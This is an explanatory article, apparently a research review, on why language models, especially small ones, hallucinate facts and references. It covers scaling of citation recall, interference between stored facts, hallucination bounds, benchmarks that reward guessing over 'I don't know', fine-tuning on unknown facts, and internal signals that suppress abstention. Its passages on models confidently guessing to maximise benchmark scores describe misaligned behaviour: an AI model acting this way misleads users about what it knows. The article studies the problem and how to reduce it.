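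$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

*P* is the model's size in billions of parameters, and *S* is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex. The sigmoid function σ turns any number *z* into a value between 0 and 1, and its value is 0.5 when *z* = 0.

The fitted value of α is 1.48, so making a model ten times larger adds 1.48 to *z*. The value of β is 0.46, so having ten times as many works on a topic adds only 0.46. A topic would need about 1,600 times as many works to raise *z* as much as a tenfold increase in model size does. The constant γ is −5.19. For a 1-billion-parameter model, log *P* is zero, so only the topic term offsets γ.

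These are the formula's predictions for three of the topics:

| Topic (works in OpenAlex) | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change (1,222,665) | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Malaria prevention (13,463) | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas (32) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

An 8-billion-parameter model would need about 240 million works on a topic to reach 0.5, far more than any topic in the study has. By this measure, a typical small model is unreliable on every topic, even the most popular.

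The formula explains about 60% of the variance in quality. Model size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18%.

### Interference between stored facts

Smith and colleagues base the formula on the idea that facts stored in the same network interfere with one another. A model represents each fact as a direction in a space with many dimensions. At most *N* directions in an *N*-dimensional space can be at right angles to each other, so a model with more facts than dimensions must use some directions that overlap, which researchers call superposition. When the model retrieves one fact, it also picks up a little of the facts that overlap with it.

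Two random directions in *N* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*N*. As a simplification, Smith and colleagues treat this overlap as the noise level and assume that the model recalls fact *i* if its signal is stronger:

$$s_i > \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With 100 dimensions the noise level is 0.1, and with 10,000 it is 0.01. A fact with a signal of 0.05 is therefore recoverable only in the larger space. More mentions in the training text strengthen the signal, so a small model can still recall very common facts.

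To get from this rule to the formula, Smith and colleagues assume that the number of usable dimensions grows as a power of model size and that signal strength grows as a power of frequency. They also rely on Zipf's law, under which a few concepts are very common and frequency falls steeply with rank. These assumptions make the share of recalled facts a power of *P* multiplied by a power of *S*, so its logarithm is a weighted sum of log *P* and log *S*. Smith and colleagues chose the sigmoid to keep the score between 0 and 1, and they acknowledge that the theory does not require it.

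### From templates to real references

The sigmoid has a flat bottom, a steep middle and a flat top. Models at the bottom fill in templates. Only 22 of the 215 references from Llama 3.2 1B could be verified. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, each with a different year. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames across 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics. The prompt asked for a list without commentary, which discouraged the models from saying they knew too few references. However, models often answer when they lack the fact, even if they are free to decline.

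In the middle, reference quality improves steadily with model size and topic frequency. Llama 3.1's share of fully verified references was 30% at 8 billion parameters, 63% at 70 billion and 72% at 405 billion. Many of the other references were real papers with a wrong detail, such as the year or a co-author.

The largest models already recall most references on common topics, so further growth helps mainly with rare ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the dropout topic, though their published constants give about 33 trillion. Both figures are far larger than the largest model they tested.

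### How far to trust the formula

The number of works on a topic is only a proxy for how often its facts appear in the training text, which was not available for the study. It also measures how many correct answers are available. A model asked for references on energy can choose from millions of works, but ten correct references on rural school dropout prevention would be almost a third of the works OpenAlex lists on that topic. Rare topics would therefore be harder even if a model remembered every work equally well.

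The models also chose which references to list. If they tended to list famous works first, the scores describe the references they know best and overstate how much of a field the models can recall. A question about one particular paper would be a harder test.

A comparison of citation counts partly addresses the first problem. The references that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for those recalled by the 405-billion-parameter base model. Across ten models, larger ones tended to recall less-cited papers. The interference account predicts this pattern, since training text probably mentions highly cited papers more often. The pattern is harder to explain by the number of works on a topic.

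The evidence on individual model families is limited. The study included three models each from Mistral and Qwen, four from Gemma and six from Llama, and the six Llamas came in only four sizes. A line through three points can fit well by chance. The fit across all 16 models is better evidence, but those models differ in training as well as size.

Those differences are large. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 on average and Qwen3 8B scored 0.05, although the formula predicts the same score for both. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.61, while the later Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.45. The 40% of the variance that the formula doesn't explain therefore includes much of what someone would want to know when choosing between two small models.

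The data are stronger evidence that recall is linked to size and frequency than that interference causes the link. The study did not measure overlap inside the models, and a model that stored the most common facts first until it ran out of room would produce a similar pattern. Allen-Zhu and Li's extra biographies are experimental evidence that facts compete, but much of the competition seems to happen during learning. When models trained with the extra text saw each useful fact 1,000 times instead of 100, they stored only 1.3 times less than models that saw each fact 100 times without it. More repetition would not have helped so much if lack of room were the main problem.

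### Can better training make up for size?

Distillation, a common way to train small models, seems to make factual recall worse. The small model learns to match the probabilities that another, usually larger, model (the teacher) assigns to each next token. Suppose a training text gives Naypyidaw as the capital of Myanmar, but the teacher assigns Naypyidaw a probability of only 0.3. Ordinary training pushes the small model's probability towards 1, while distillation pushes it towards 0.3. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) found that distilled models recalled fewer facts than models trained in the ordinary way, especially where the teacher was uncertain. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect on memorised text. A distilled model with 2.8 billion parameters memorised 0.06% of its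 training examples, compared with 0.27% for an ordinary model of the same size.

Rewriting the training text works much better. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model come up with ways to study each document, such as paraphrasing it or linking its facts to others, and then use them to write new training text. They first used only the Wikipedia articles behind 3,449 difficult questions. Beforehand, Llama 3.1 8B answered 7% of the questions correctly. Training on repeated copies of the original articles raised this to 16%, training on paraphrases to 26%, and the full method to 66%.

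Lin and colleagues then applied the method to all of Wikipedia, which produced a trillion tokens of new text. The table compares the resulting model, WikiExpert-8B, with the original model and a much larger Llama. The comparison uses SimpleQA, a set of difficult questions about obscure facts, and two sets of more ordinary questions.

| Question set | Llama 8B | WikiExpert-8B | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
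| SimpleQA | 7.3% | 23.5% | 17.1% |
| Natural Questions | 29.0% | 31.2% | 41.5% |
| TriviaQA | 64.3% | 68.5% | 82.7% |

WikiExpert-8B beat a model 50 times its size on obscure facts, so the original 8-billion-parameter model had not reached its storage limit. But WikiExpert-8B stayed well behind that larger model on the ordinary questions and missed three-quarters of SimpleQA. In the smaller experiment, training on 4 or 16 times as many Wikipedia articles substantially reduced accuracy on the original questions. Lin and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by making larger updates to the parameters and mixing in more general text.

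Wang and colleagues extracted individual facts from passages and then generated text about each one, because a language model that rewrites a whole passage often leaves out table rows, exact dates and minor names. Training on this text raised the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3's score on PopQA from 23.1% to 29.8%, slightly above the 29.2% that a 32-billion-parameter model scored without it. The same training raised the larger model to 37.2%, so the gap between the two sizes did not close. On SimpleQA, the small model scored 5.6% after the training, below the 5.9% that the large model scored without it.

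Such gains do not seem to have spread to small models in general. Bojie Li tested open models of 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters on 1,400 questions of varying obscurity, later reduced to 1,311. Across 93 models, the logarithm of the parameter count explained 91% of the variance in accuracy. That figure probably overstates the link, because Li had removed questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one missed. Among 100 models with known release dates, newer ones were not measurably more accurate than older ones of the same size. Newer small models reason much better than older ones, but they do not necessarily know more obscure facts.

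## Why a model answers when it lacks the fact

A model that lacks a fact could answer "I don't know", but it often guesses instead. Researchers have proposed several reasons. Pretraining teaches a model to produce plausible text whether or not it has the facts. Benchmarks give points for lucky guesses and none for abstaining. Later training can push a model to state facts it never learned, and a familiar name can switch off an internal signal that would otherwise lead it to abstain. More than one of these causes can contribute to the same wrong answer.

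### Pretraining favours plausible guesses

During pretraining, a model learns to give high probability to text like its training text, and nothing marks a statement as true or false. Kalai and colleagues argue that this leads to false statements even if the training text contains no errors. A model could avoid false statements by always outputting "I don't know" or by only repeating sentences from that error-free text, but then it wouldn't match the overall distribution of the text, which is the goal of pretraining.

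Their proof links writing true statements to recognising them. Imagine a list in which half the statements are true ones from the kind of text the model trains on, and half are picked at random from all the plausible false ones. Any language model can be turned into a classifier for this list. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible false statements, and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

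$$\text{err} \ge 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates a false statement, err with the subscript *class* is the share of the list that the classifier gets wrong, and |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as valid and the share of real text those statements make up.

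Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday. One date is right and 364 are wrong, and the model can do no better than give each a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It is wrong about the true half of the list, so its error rate is 1/2, and δ is zero because it accepts no dates. The formula then gives 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or about 0.997, which is almost exactly the model's chance of writing a wrong date, 364/365.

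Suppose that one in ten real texts describes the birthday as unknown, while the model always answers "I don't know". The model never writes a wrong date, but it gives a probability of 1 to a statement that makes up only 0.1 of the text, so δ is 0.9 and the bound falls to zero. To avoid false answers about birthdays it has not seen, a model has to abstain more often than its training text does, and pretraining tends to reduce that mismatch.

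To estimate how often this situation arises, Kalai and colleagues use a method devised by Alan Turing. If 20% of the items in a sample appear exactly once, there is a chance of about 20% that the next item will be new. Applied to birthdays, this means that if 20% of the birthday mentions in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once, roughly another 20% of birthday questions will concern people whose birthday never appeared. The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

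$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The singleton rate, sr, is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. *N* is the number of training examples. The second term uses the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the model must give a false answer at least 18% of the time. With 1 million examples, the correction terms reduce this minimum to about 8%.

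The bound predicts errors about facts that never appeared, and a model could in principle memorise those that appeared once. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get close to the bound. Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version, which did not include questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

The proof assumes that facts follow no pattern, so the model cannot work out one from another. Birthdays fit this assumption well, but a name often gives a clue to a person's nationality. The proof also assumes that users ask the same mix of questions as the training text contains. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and expect more errors where it does not hold. Real training text also contains falsehoods, which models can repeat.

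The result applies only to calibrated models, mainly base models. Kalai and colleagues cite GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. They argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a program with a fixed database of answers and a calculator could answer "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate.

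The singleton bound also does little to explain why small models make more errors than large ones, because it is the same for a model of any size trained on the same text. Small models miss even facts that appear many times. Kalai and colleagues treat these misses as a separate kind of error, which occurs when a model cannot represent the pattern well. Their example is an old type of model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It cannot tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the pronoun that decides this comes more than two words earlier, and more training text would not help. They suggest that invented academic references may have a similar cause, since most publications are mentioned in several places. That fits the finding that recall of references improves with model size.

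### Marking schemes that reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but the usual benchmarks count an abstention as a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs *L* points and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)L$$

Answering gives a higher expected score than abstaining if *p*, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer. Most benchmarks set *L* to zero, so even guessing a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, raises the expected score. The table shows the expected score for four levels of certainty.

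| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| *Answering pays above* | *0%* | *50%* | *75%* | *90%* |

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The instructions for the other, WildBench, suggest 3 or 4 points out of ten for a response that does not help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair one with some false statements, so a guess may still score higher than "I don't know". The review included the benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which is especially relevant to small models because it ranked openly available models until 2025.

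Accuracy can be a poor guide to how often a model guesses, as OpenAI's own figures show. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, without web search. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when it answered | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% | −0.04 |
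| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% | −0.51 |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

A revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), repeated the comparison with GPT-5-mini. With no marking scheme in the prompt, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and abstained on 63.2%. Kalai and colleagues then told the model that only correct answers would earn credit, so it should make its best guess. Abstentions fell to 1.5% and accuracy rose to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%, but wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Roughly nine in ten of the extra answers were wrong, so most of the original abstentions had avoided a wrong answer.

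The same paper tested whether accuracy scores discourage developers from reducing hallucinations. Four large models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, which would lower its score on an ordinary leaderboard. When each wrong answer carried a penalty of 1, the same change raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52.

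Stating the penalty in the prompt helped, and the four models abstained more often as the penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero when they answered without the two-answer check, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question.

These results show that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes. GPT-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini differ in other ways besides their tendency to guess, so a stronger test would train the same model twice under different marking schemes. OpenAI also released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than an older model, so release decisions clearly don't depend only on accuracy scores. The incentive also cannot explain why base models guess, except where developers choose pretraining methods by benchmark score.

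### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Instruction tuning is a form of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. People or other models write the example answers, which often contain facts the model being trained lacks. Several researchers, including John Schulman and Yoav Goldberg in 2023, suspected that training on such answers teaches a model to state things it has no basis for.

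Gekhman and colleagues ran the first detailed test, using the PaLM 2-S base model and the four categories of known and unknown facts described earlier. They made fine-tuning sets of equal size, each with about 6,000 questions and answers, and varied the share of Unknown facts. They trained a copy of the model on each set and tested it on different questions, which it could answer only from facts learned in pretraining. They compared stopping when performance peaked on a separate set of questions, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, with stopping after 50 passes, when the model had memorised all of the data.

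The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the others. At the early stopping point, it had learned most of the Known facts but few of the Unknown ones, and removing the Unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference to its accuracy. After 50 passes, the Unknown facts did clear harm. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the effect with a linear formula:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

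The two *N*s are the numbers of Known and Unknown training facts the model has learned so far, and |*D*| is the size of the training set. If half the set is Unknown, learning all the Unknown facts should reduce accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 percentage points. Measured accuracy for such a set fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes. The formula explains 86% of the variance in accuracy.

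Accuracy fell most when every training fact was Unknown, from 37.5% to 25.8% overall and from 95.6% to 55.8% on HighlyKnown questions, which the original model had answered correctly under all ten prompts. Training only on MaybeKnown facts gave the highest overall accuracy, which barely fell, from 43.6% at the early stopping point to 43.2% after 50 passes.

The effect also spread to kinds of questions that were not in the training set. Training the model on answers it did not already know to questions such as "Where is this place located?" could reduce its accuracy on questions such as "Who founded this company?" Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model had probably learned a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge does not support.

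Another possible explanation is that learning thousands of new facts damaged the model's access to old ones, much as facts compete for storage during pretraining. The models in this experiment answered every question at both stopping points, so the drop in accuracy shows that they lost known facts, but not that they became more willing to answer questions about unknown ones.

Gekhman and colleagues also tested abstention by replacing the answer to each Unknown question in the half-Unknown set with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, the model trained on this set answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions, compared with 57% for the model trained on the original answers, but it also gave fewer correct answers, about 36% compared with 43%. The same base model can therefore learn to guess or to abstain on questions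 it cannot answer, depending on the training examples.

Later work mostly supports these findings. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two studies that help explain the mechanism. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that when a fine-tuned model meets an unfamiliar question, its response resembles the responses it learned for unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues (2025) found that after a model learns a new fact, the words in the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts. For example, a model that has just learned that an obscure village is in Hubbard County might start placing other villages there.

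Gekhman and colleagues cite three more studies with similar results. Ghosal and colleagues (2024) found that models fine-tuned on well-known facts were more accurate than models fine-tuned on obscure ones. Lin and colleagues (2024) found that training on answers written using retrieved documents made a model less factual, perhaps because the documents introduced new facts. Ren and colleagues (2024) found much the same on multiple-choice questions. The developers of Llama 3 have since tried to keep their instruction-tuning examples consistent with what the model learned in pretraining.

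The main experiment used only one model and tested only short answers. Most of the harm also appeared well after a careful developer would have stopped training. But the problem may be worse for small models. If developers fine-tune a small model and a large one on the same answers, more of those answers will be new to the small one, because it has stored fewer facts.

### When a familiar name suppresses abstention

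A model that has learned to abstain still needs a way to tell when it should. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for an internal signal of this in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They excluded the rest.

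To find the signal, they used sparse autoencoders, which break down the numbers inside a model into a larger set of components, only a few of which are active at once. For each component, they compared how often it was active on unknown and known names:

$$s_{\text{unknown}} = f_{\text{unknown}} - f_{\text{known}}$$

A component that was active on 80% of unknown names and 10% of known ones would score 0.7. Ferrando and colleagues looked for components that scored well on all four types of name and found the best ones in the model's middle layers. One component was active for the made-up player "Wilson Brown", the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented film "20 Angry Men". Another was active for LeBron James and "12 Angry Men".

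They then changed the strength of these signals in the instruction-tuned 2-billion-parameter model and asked it 100 questions about unknown names. Normally it declined some of them. When they strengthened the "unknown" signal, it declined almost all of them, and the same change made it decline a question about a famous basketball player. When they altered the model so it could no longer produce the "unknown" signal, it declined far less often. Strengthening the "known" signal made the model invent details in response to a question about Wilson Brown that it had previously declined.

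Attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, normally move facts from the position of a name to the position where the answer will appear. Ferrando and colleagues also found that the "unknown" signal weakens this transfer. The autoencoders had been trained on the base model, so the signals exist before instruction tuning. Instruction tuning then seems to connect them to declining to answer. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

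The evidence from removing the "unknown" signal is stronger than the evidence from strengthening the "known" signal. Removing the "unknown" signal had a large effect, while strengthening the "known" signal reduced abstention only slightly across the 100 questions, perhaps because the model already answered many of them. Strengthening also used an artificial push about twice as large as the internal state it acted on, which may not reflect ordinary use. Removal avoids that problem. Some of the labels are probably wrong as well, since a model can correctly guess two facts about a name it does not recognise.

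*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight model. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, the model declines unfamiliar questions by default, but signals for known names override this, sometimes wrongly. A review of the paper gives the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as an example. His name may be familiar enough to stop the model from declining, even if it lacks the particular fact the user wants.

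This would explain why a model might decline to give the birthday of a made-up person but invent one for a minor public figure, since the signals concern the name rather than the particular fact being asked for. A small model may be especially prone to this error if it has seen many names often enough to recognise them but has stored few facts about each. That is plausible, but neither study compared how often the error happens in models of different sizes. The explanation applies only to models that have learned to decline, because a base model may have the signals without any habit of abstaining for them to trigger.

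### Does small size itself make a model answer too readily?

Kalai and colleagues argue that it can be easier for a small model to recognise its limits. A model that knows no Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some has to work out how confident it should be. They add that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate.

The example is an easy case, though, because the model knows no Māori at all. A small model asked for a minor politician's birthday may recognise the politician and know that the answer is a date, but not know which date. It is then in the same position as the model that knows some Māori. Small models probably face many such questions, because their knowledge has so many gaps. Kalai and colleagues report no experiment on this.

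Some results for OpenAI's GPT-5 models are relevant here, although OpenAI has not published the models' sizes and all of them may be larger than 8 billion parameters. Wizwand's leaderboard *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web* lists results for three versions, and its figures for the mini version match OpenAI's. The last column shows how often each model gave a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, when it did not give the correct one.

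| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong answers as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 35% |

The largest model was by far the most likely to guess when it lacked the answer. The two smaller ones guessed about equally often, although nano answered only half as many questions correctly as mini. o4-mini guessed on 99% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, so training seems to affect guessing more than size does. Only 26% of the answers nano gave were correct, compared with 46% for mini, because nano knew less and did not abstain enough to make up for it.

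Much smaller models may also have internal signs of uncertainty that don't appear in their answers. An informal experiment published online tested two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, with pairs of questions. In one pair, the first question was about the freezing point of water at standard atmospheric pressure, and the second was about its freezing point on the invented Planet Xylon. At each layer, the experimenter converted the model's internal numbers into probabilities for the next token, as if processing had stopped there, and added up the probabilities of words such as "unknown", "unsure" and "fictional".

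For the invented planet, this total rose sharply in layer 11 of the Llama model and layer 8 of the Qwen model, then fell in later layers. The experimenter concluded that the models detect uncertainty and then suppress it. Replacing the output of selected attention heads with their output for the real question reduced the total by about 14% in Llama and 7% in Qwen.

This is weak evidence for suppression. The word list included "made", "up" and the fragment "'t", which are common in text that expresses no doubt. Some of the changes the experimenter took as signs of suppression raised the total probability by only about 0.00001 or 0.00002. One of the heads paid more attention to the invented words, so it may detect rare words rather than missing knowledge. The experiment used few questions and no larger models for comparison. It also did not test whether strengthening the supposed signal would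 make either model abstain.

When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the signal in a 2-billion-parameter model, it declined nearly every question about unknown names. A model of that size can therefore both detect unfamiliar names and abstain. Kim and colleagues found similar evidence in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, which expressed much more uncertainty once a prompt allowed "I don't know". Small models have more gaps in their knowledge, but whether they guess or abstain seems to depend largely on their training and the prompt.

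## How answer consistency is measured

Every measure of consistency compares several answers to one question with each other, without using the correct answer. The measures differ in what changes between answers, which may be the question's wording, the order of the options or only the random sampling. They also differ in how they turn the matches into a score.

Suppose a small model answers the question about Myanmar's capital ten times, giving Yangon six times, Naypyidaw three times and Mandalay once. These answers could come from ten wordings of the question under greedy decoding or from ten random samples of one wording. The consistency score is calculated the same way in both cases, but the two scores can differ widely for the same model. For example, the imaginary Model A has perfect paraphrase consistency, but its average probability is 0.45, so random samples of a single wording would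 often disagree.

### Agreement between pairs of answers

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) measured how often a model gives the same answer to two wordings of the same fact. Its benchmark, ParaRel, covers 38 relations, such as "born in" and "capital of", with 328 sentence patterns in total and 2 to 20 per relation. Each pattern leaves a gap for the answer, as in "Homeland premiered on __" and "Homeland originally aired on __". The model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability on a fixed list for that relation. There is no random sampling, so only the wording can change the answer.

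A fact with *n* patterns gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of answers, and the score is the share of pairs that match. If answer *a* occurs *n* with the subscript *a* times, the score is

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\sum_a n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

The ten answers about Myanmar form 45 pairs. The six "Yangon" answers give 15 matching pairs and the three "Naypyidaw" answers give 3, so agreement is 18/45, or 0.40. To score a whole model, ParaRel averages agreement over the facts in each relation and then over the relations.

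Elazar and colleagues tested seven versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, early language models that fill gaps in a text instead of continuing it. BERT-large, which has about 340 million parameters, was the most consistent on the 31 relations that allow only one correct answer, with 61.1% agreement. It got 48.1% of facts right with one standard pattern but only 29.5% with every pattern. Its agreement was 92% for capitals and 44% for owners. For the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, it completed "was born in" with Amsterdam, which is correct, "is native to" with Madagascar, and "is a __-born person" with Luxembourg.

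BERT-large was more consistent on facts it got right with at least one pattern (65.2%) than on facts it never got right (48.1%). The true difference may be larger, because a model that gives many different answers has more chances to give the right one. A match is still weak evidence of knowledge, since almost half of the pairs matched on facts the model never got right.

### The share of the commonest answer

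A simpler measure is the share of answers that agree with the commonest one. Flouro and Chadwick call it PC@k, for paraphrase consistency over *k* rewordings. Again, only the wording changes:

$$\text{PC@}k = \frac{\max_a n_a}{k}$$

The Myanmar answers score 6/10, or 0.60. With *k* answers, the lowest possible score is 1/*k*, so a model that gives ten different answers still scores 0.10. In Flouro and Chadwick's test of 50 factual prompts with ten rewordings each, Qwen3-0.6B averaged 0.44.

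PC@k does not measure how the remaining answers are spread, as the table shows. The last column gives the entropy, explained below, which is higher when answers are more varied.

| Split of ten answers | Commonest share | Pairwise agreement | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 6, 4 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 1.23 |

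The most common answer's share is also too high on average when few answers are sampled. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this a winner's curse in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, because the same samples are used to pick the most common answer and to score it. Suppose a model chooses evenly among four answers, so that each has a true probability of 0.25. In ten samples, one answer usually gets ahead by luck, and the most common answer's share averages 0.42. It reaches 0.60 or more about 8% of the time. Pairwise agreement does not have this bias and averages exactly 0.25 in this example.

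Wang and colleagues suggest choosing the most common answer from one batch of samples and measuring its share in a second batch. The second share is an unbiased estimate of how often the model gives the chosen answer. But the chosen answer is sometimes not the one the model gives most often, so the result tends to fall below the true share of the model's most frequent answer. The method also needs extra samples, which matters on a phone or laptop.

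### Rules that sort questions into two groups

Some researchers want a verdict on each question instead of a score. Ganesh and colleagues first compute self-consistency, which they define as the probability that the model gives the same answer to two randomly chosen prompts for a question. Depending on the benchmark, the prompts differ in the order of the options, the order of the solved examples or the wording. The model's answer is always the option with the highest probability after an adjustment for length, so no sampling is involved.

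If the same prompt can be drawn twice, self-consistency for the Myanmar answers is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. If the two prompts must differ, it equals the pairwise agreement, 0.40. Ganesh and colleagues call a question prompt-agnostic if the score is at least 0.8 and prompt-sensitive if it is lower, so the Myanmar question is prompt-sensitive. With ten prompts, a 9–1 split is prompt-agnostic and an 8–2 split is prompt-sensitive under either way of counting.

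The other measure, ambiguity, is the share of questions in a benchmark on which at least two prompts produce different answers. The Myanmar question counts as ambiguous, and so would a question whose answers split 9–1. Ambiguity therefore tends to rise with the number of prompts. If each prompt independently has a 5% chance of producing an unusual answer, about 23% of questions are ambiguous with five prompts, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty. Ambiguity figures are comparable only if they come from the same number and kind of prompts.

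Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, keep the prompt the same and vary only the random draw. They ask a multiple-choice question ten times and label the model SURE if at least nine answers match, and UNSURE otherwise. The model in the Myanmar example is UNSURE because only six of its answers match. The test can stop early if the first three answers all differ, because at most eight of the ten could then match.

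They chose nine by imagining an oracle that answers correctly at a fixed rate *r*. The probability that it gets at least *p* of *M* repetitions right is

$$P = \sum_{j=p}^{M} \binom{M}{j} r^j (1-r)^{M-j}$$

An oracle with a rate of 0.99 gets at least nine out of ten right 99.6% of the time. The researchers calculated that a rate of 0.93 is enough for six out of ten, which they considered too lax. Ten out of ten needs a rate above 0.9999, which they considered excessive. They therefore say that a model that passes the nine-of-ten rule has "0.99-consistency".

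That name overstates what the test shows, because one pass cannot establish that a model gives its most common answer 99% of the time. A model with a 99% rate almost always passes, but models with lower rates often pass too. A model that gives its most common answer 90% of the time passes on 74% of questions, and one that does so 80% of the time still passes on 38%.

The result also depends on the temperature. Pinhanez and colleagues tested models at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct was SURE on 79% of questions at 0.3 and 50% at 1.0. A resampling score is therefore hard to interpret if the temperature isn't reported.

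### Semantic entropy

Answers are easy to match when they are letters or single names, but in free text a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) notes that token probabilities mix uncertainty about the meaning with uncertainty about the phrasing. A model might give similar probabilities to "It's Yangon" and "The capital is Yangon" while giving almost no probability to any other city.

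*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced a measure that separates the two, called semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues later used it to detect the arbitrary errors they call confabulations. The method keeps the prompt and temperature fixed and has three steps:

1. Sample several answers.
2. Group the answers that have the same meaning.
3. Calculate how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

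Two answers belong in the same group if each follows from the other. "Yangon" implies "a city in Myanmar", but "a city in Myanmar" doesn't imply "Yangon", so they go in different groups. Another language model usually makes these decisions, often a small one trained to recognise whether one sentence follows from another.

The spread is the entropy of the groups, where *p* with the subscript *i* is the share of answers in group *i*:

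$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The three terms for the Myanmar answers are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so the entropy is about 0.90 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Entropy would be 0 if all ten answers matched and 2.30 if all ten differed. An entropy of 0.90 is equivalent to a choice between about 2.5 equally likely answers.

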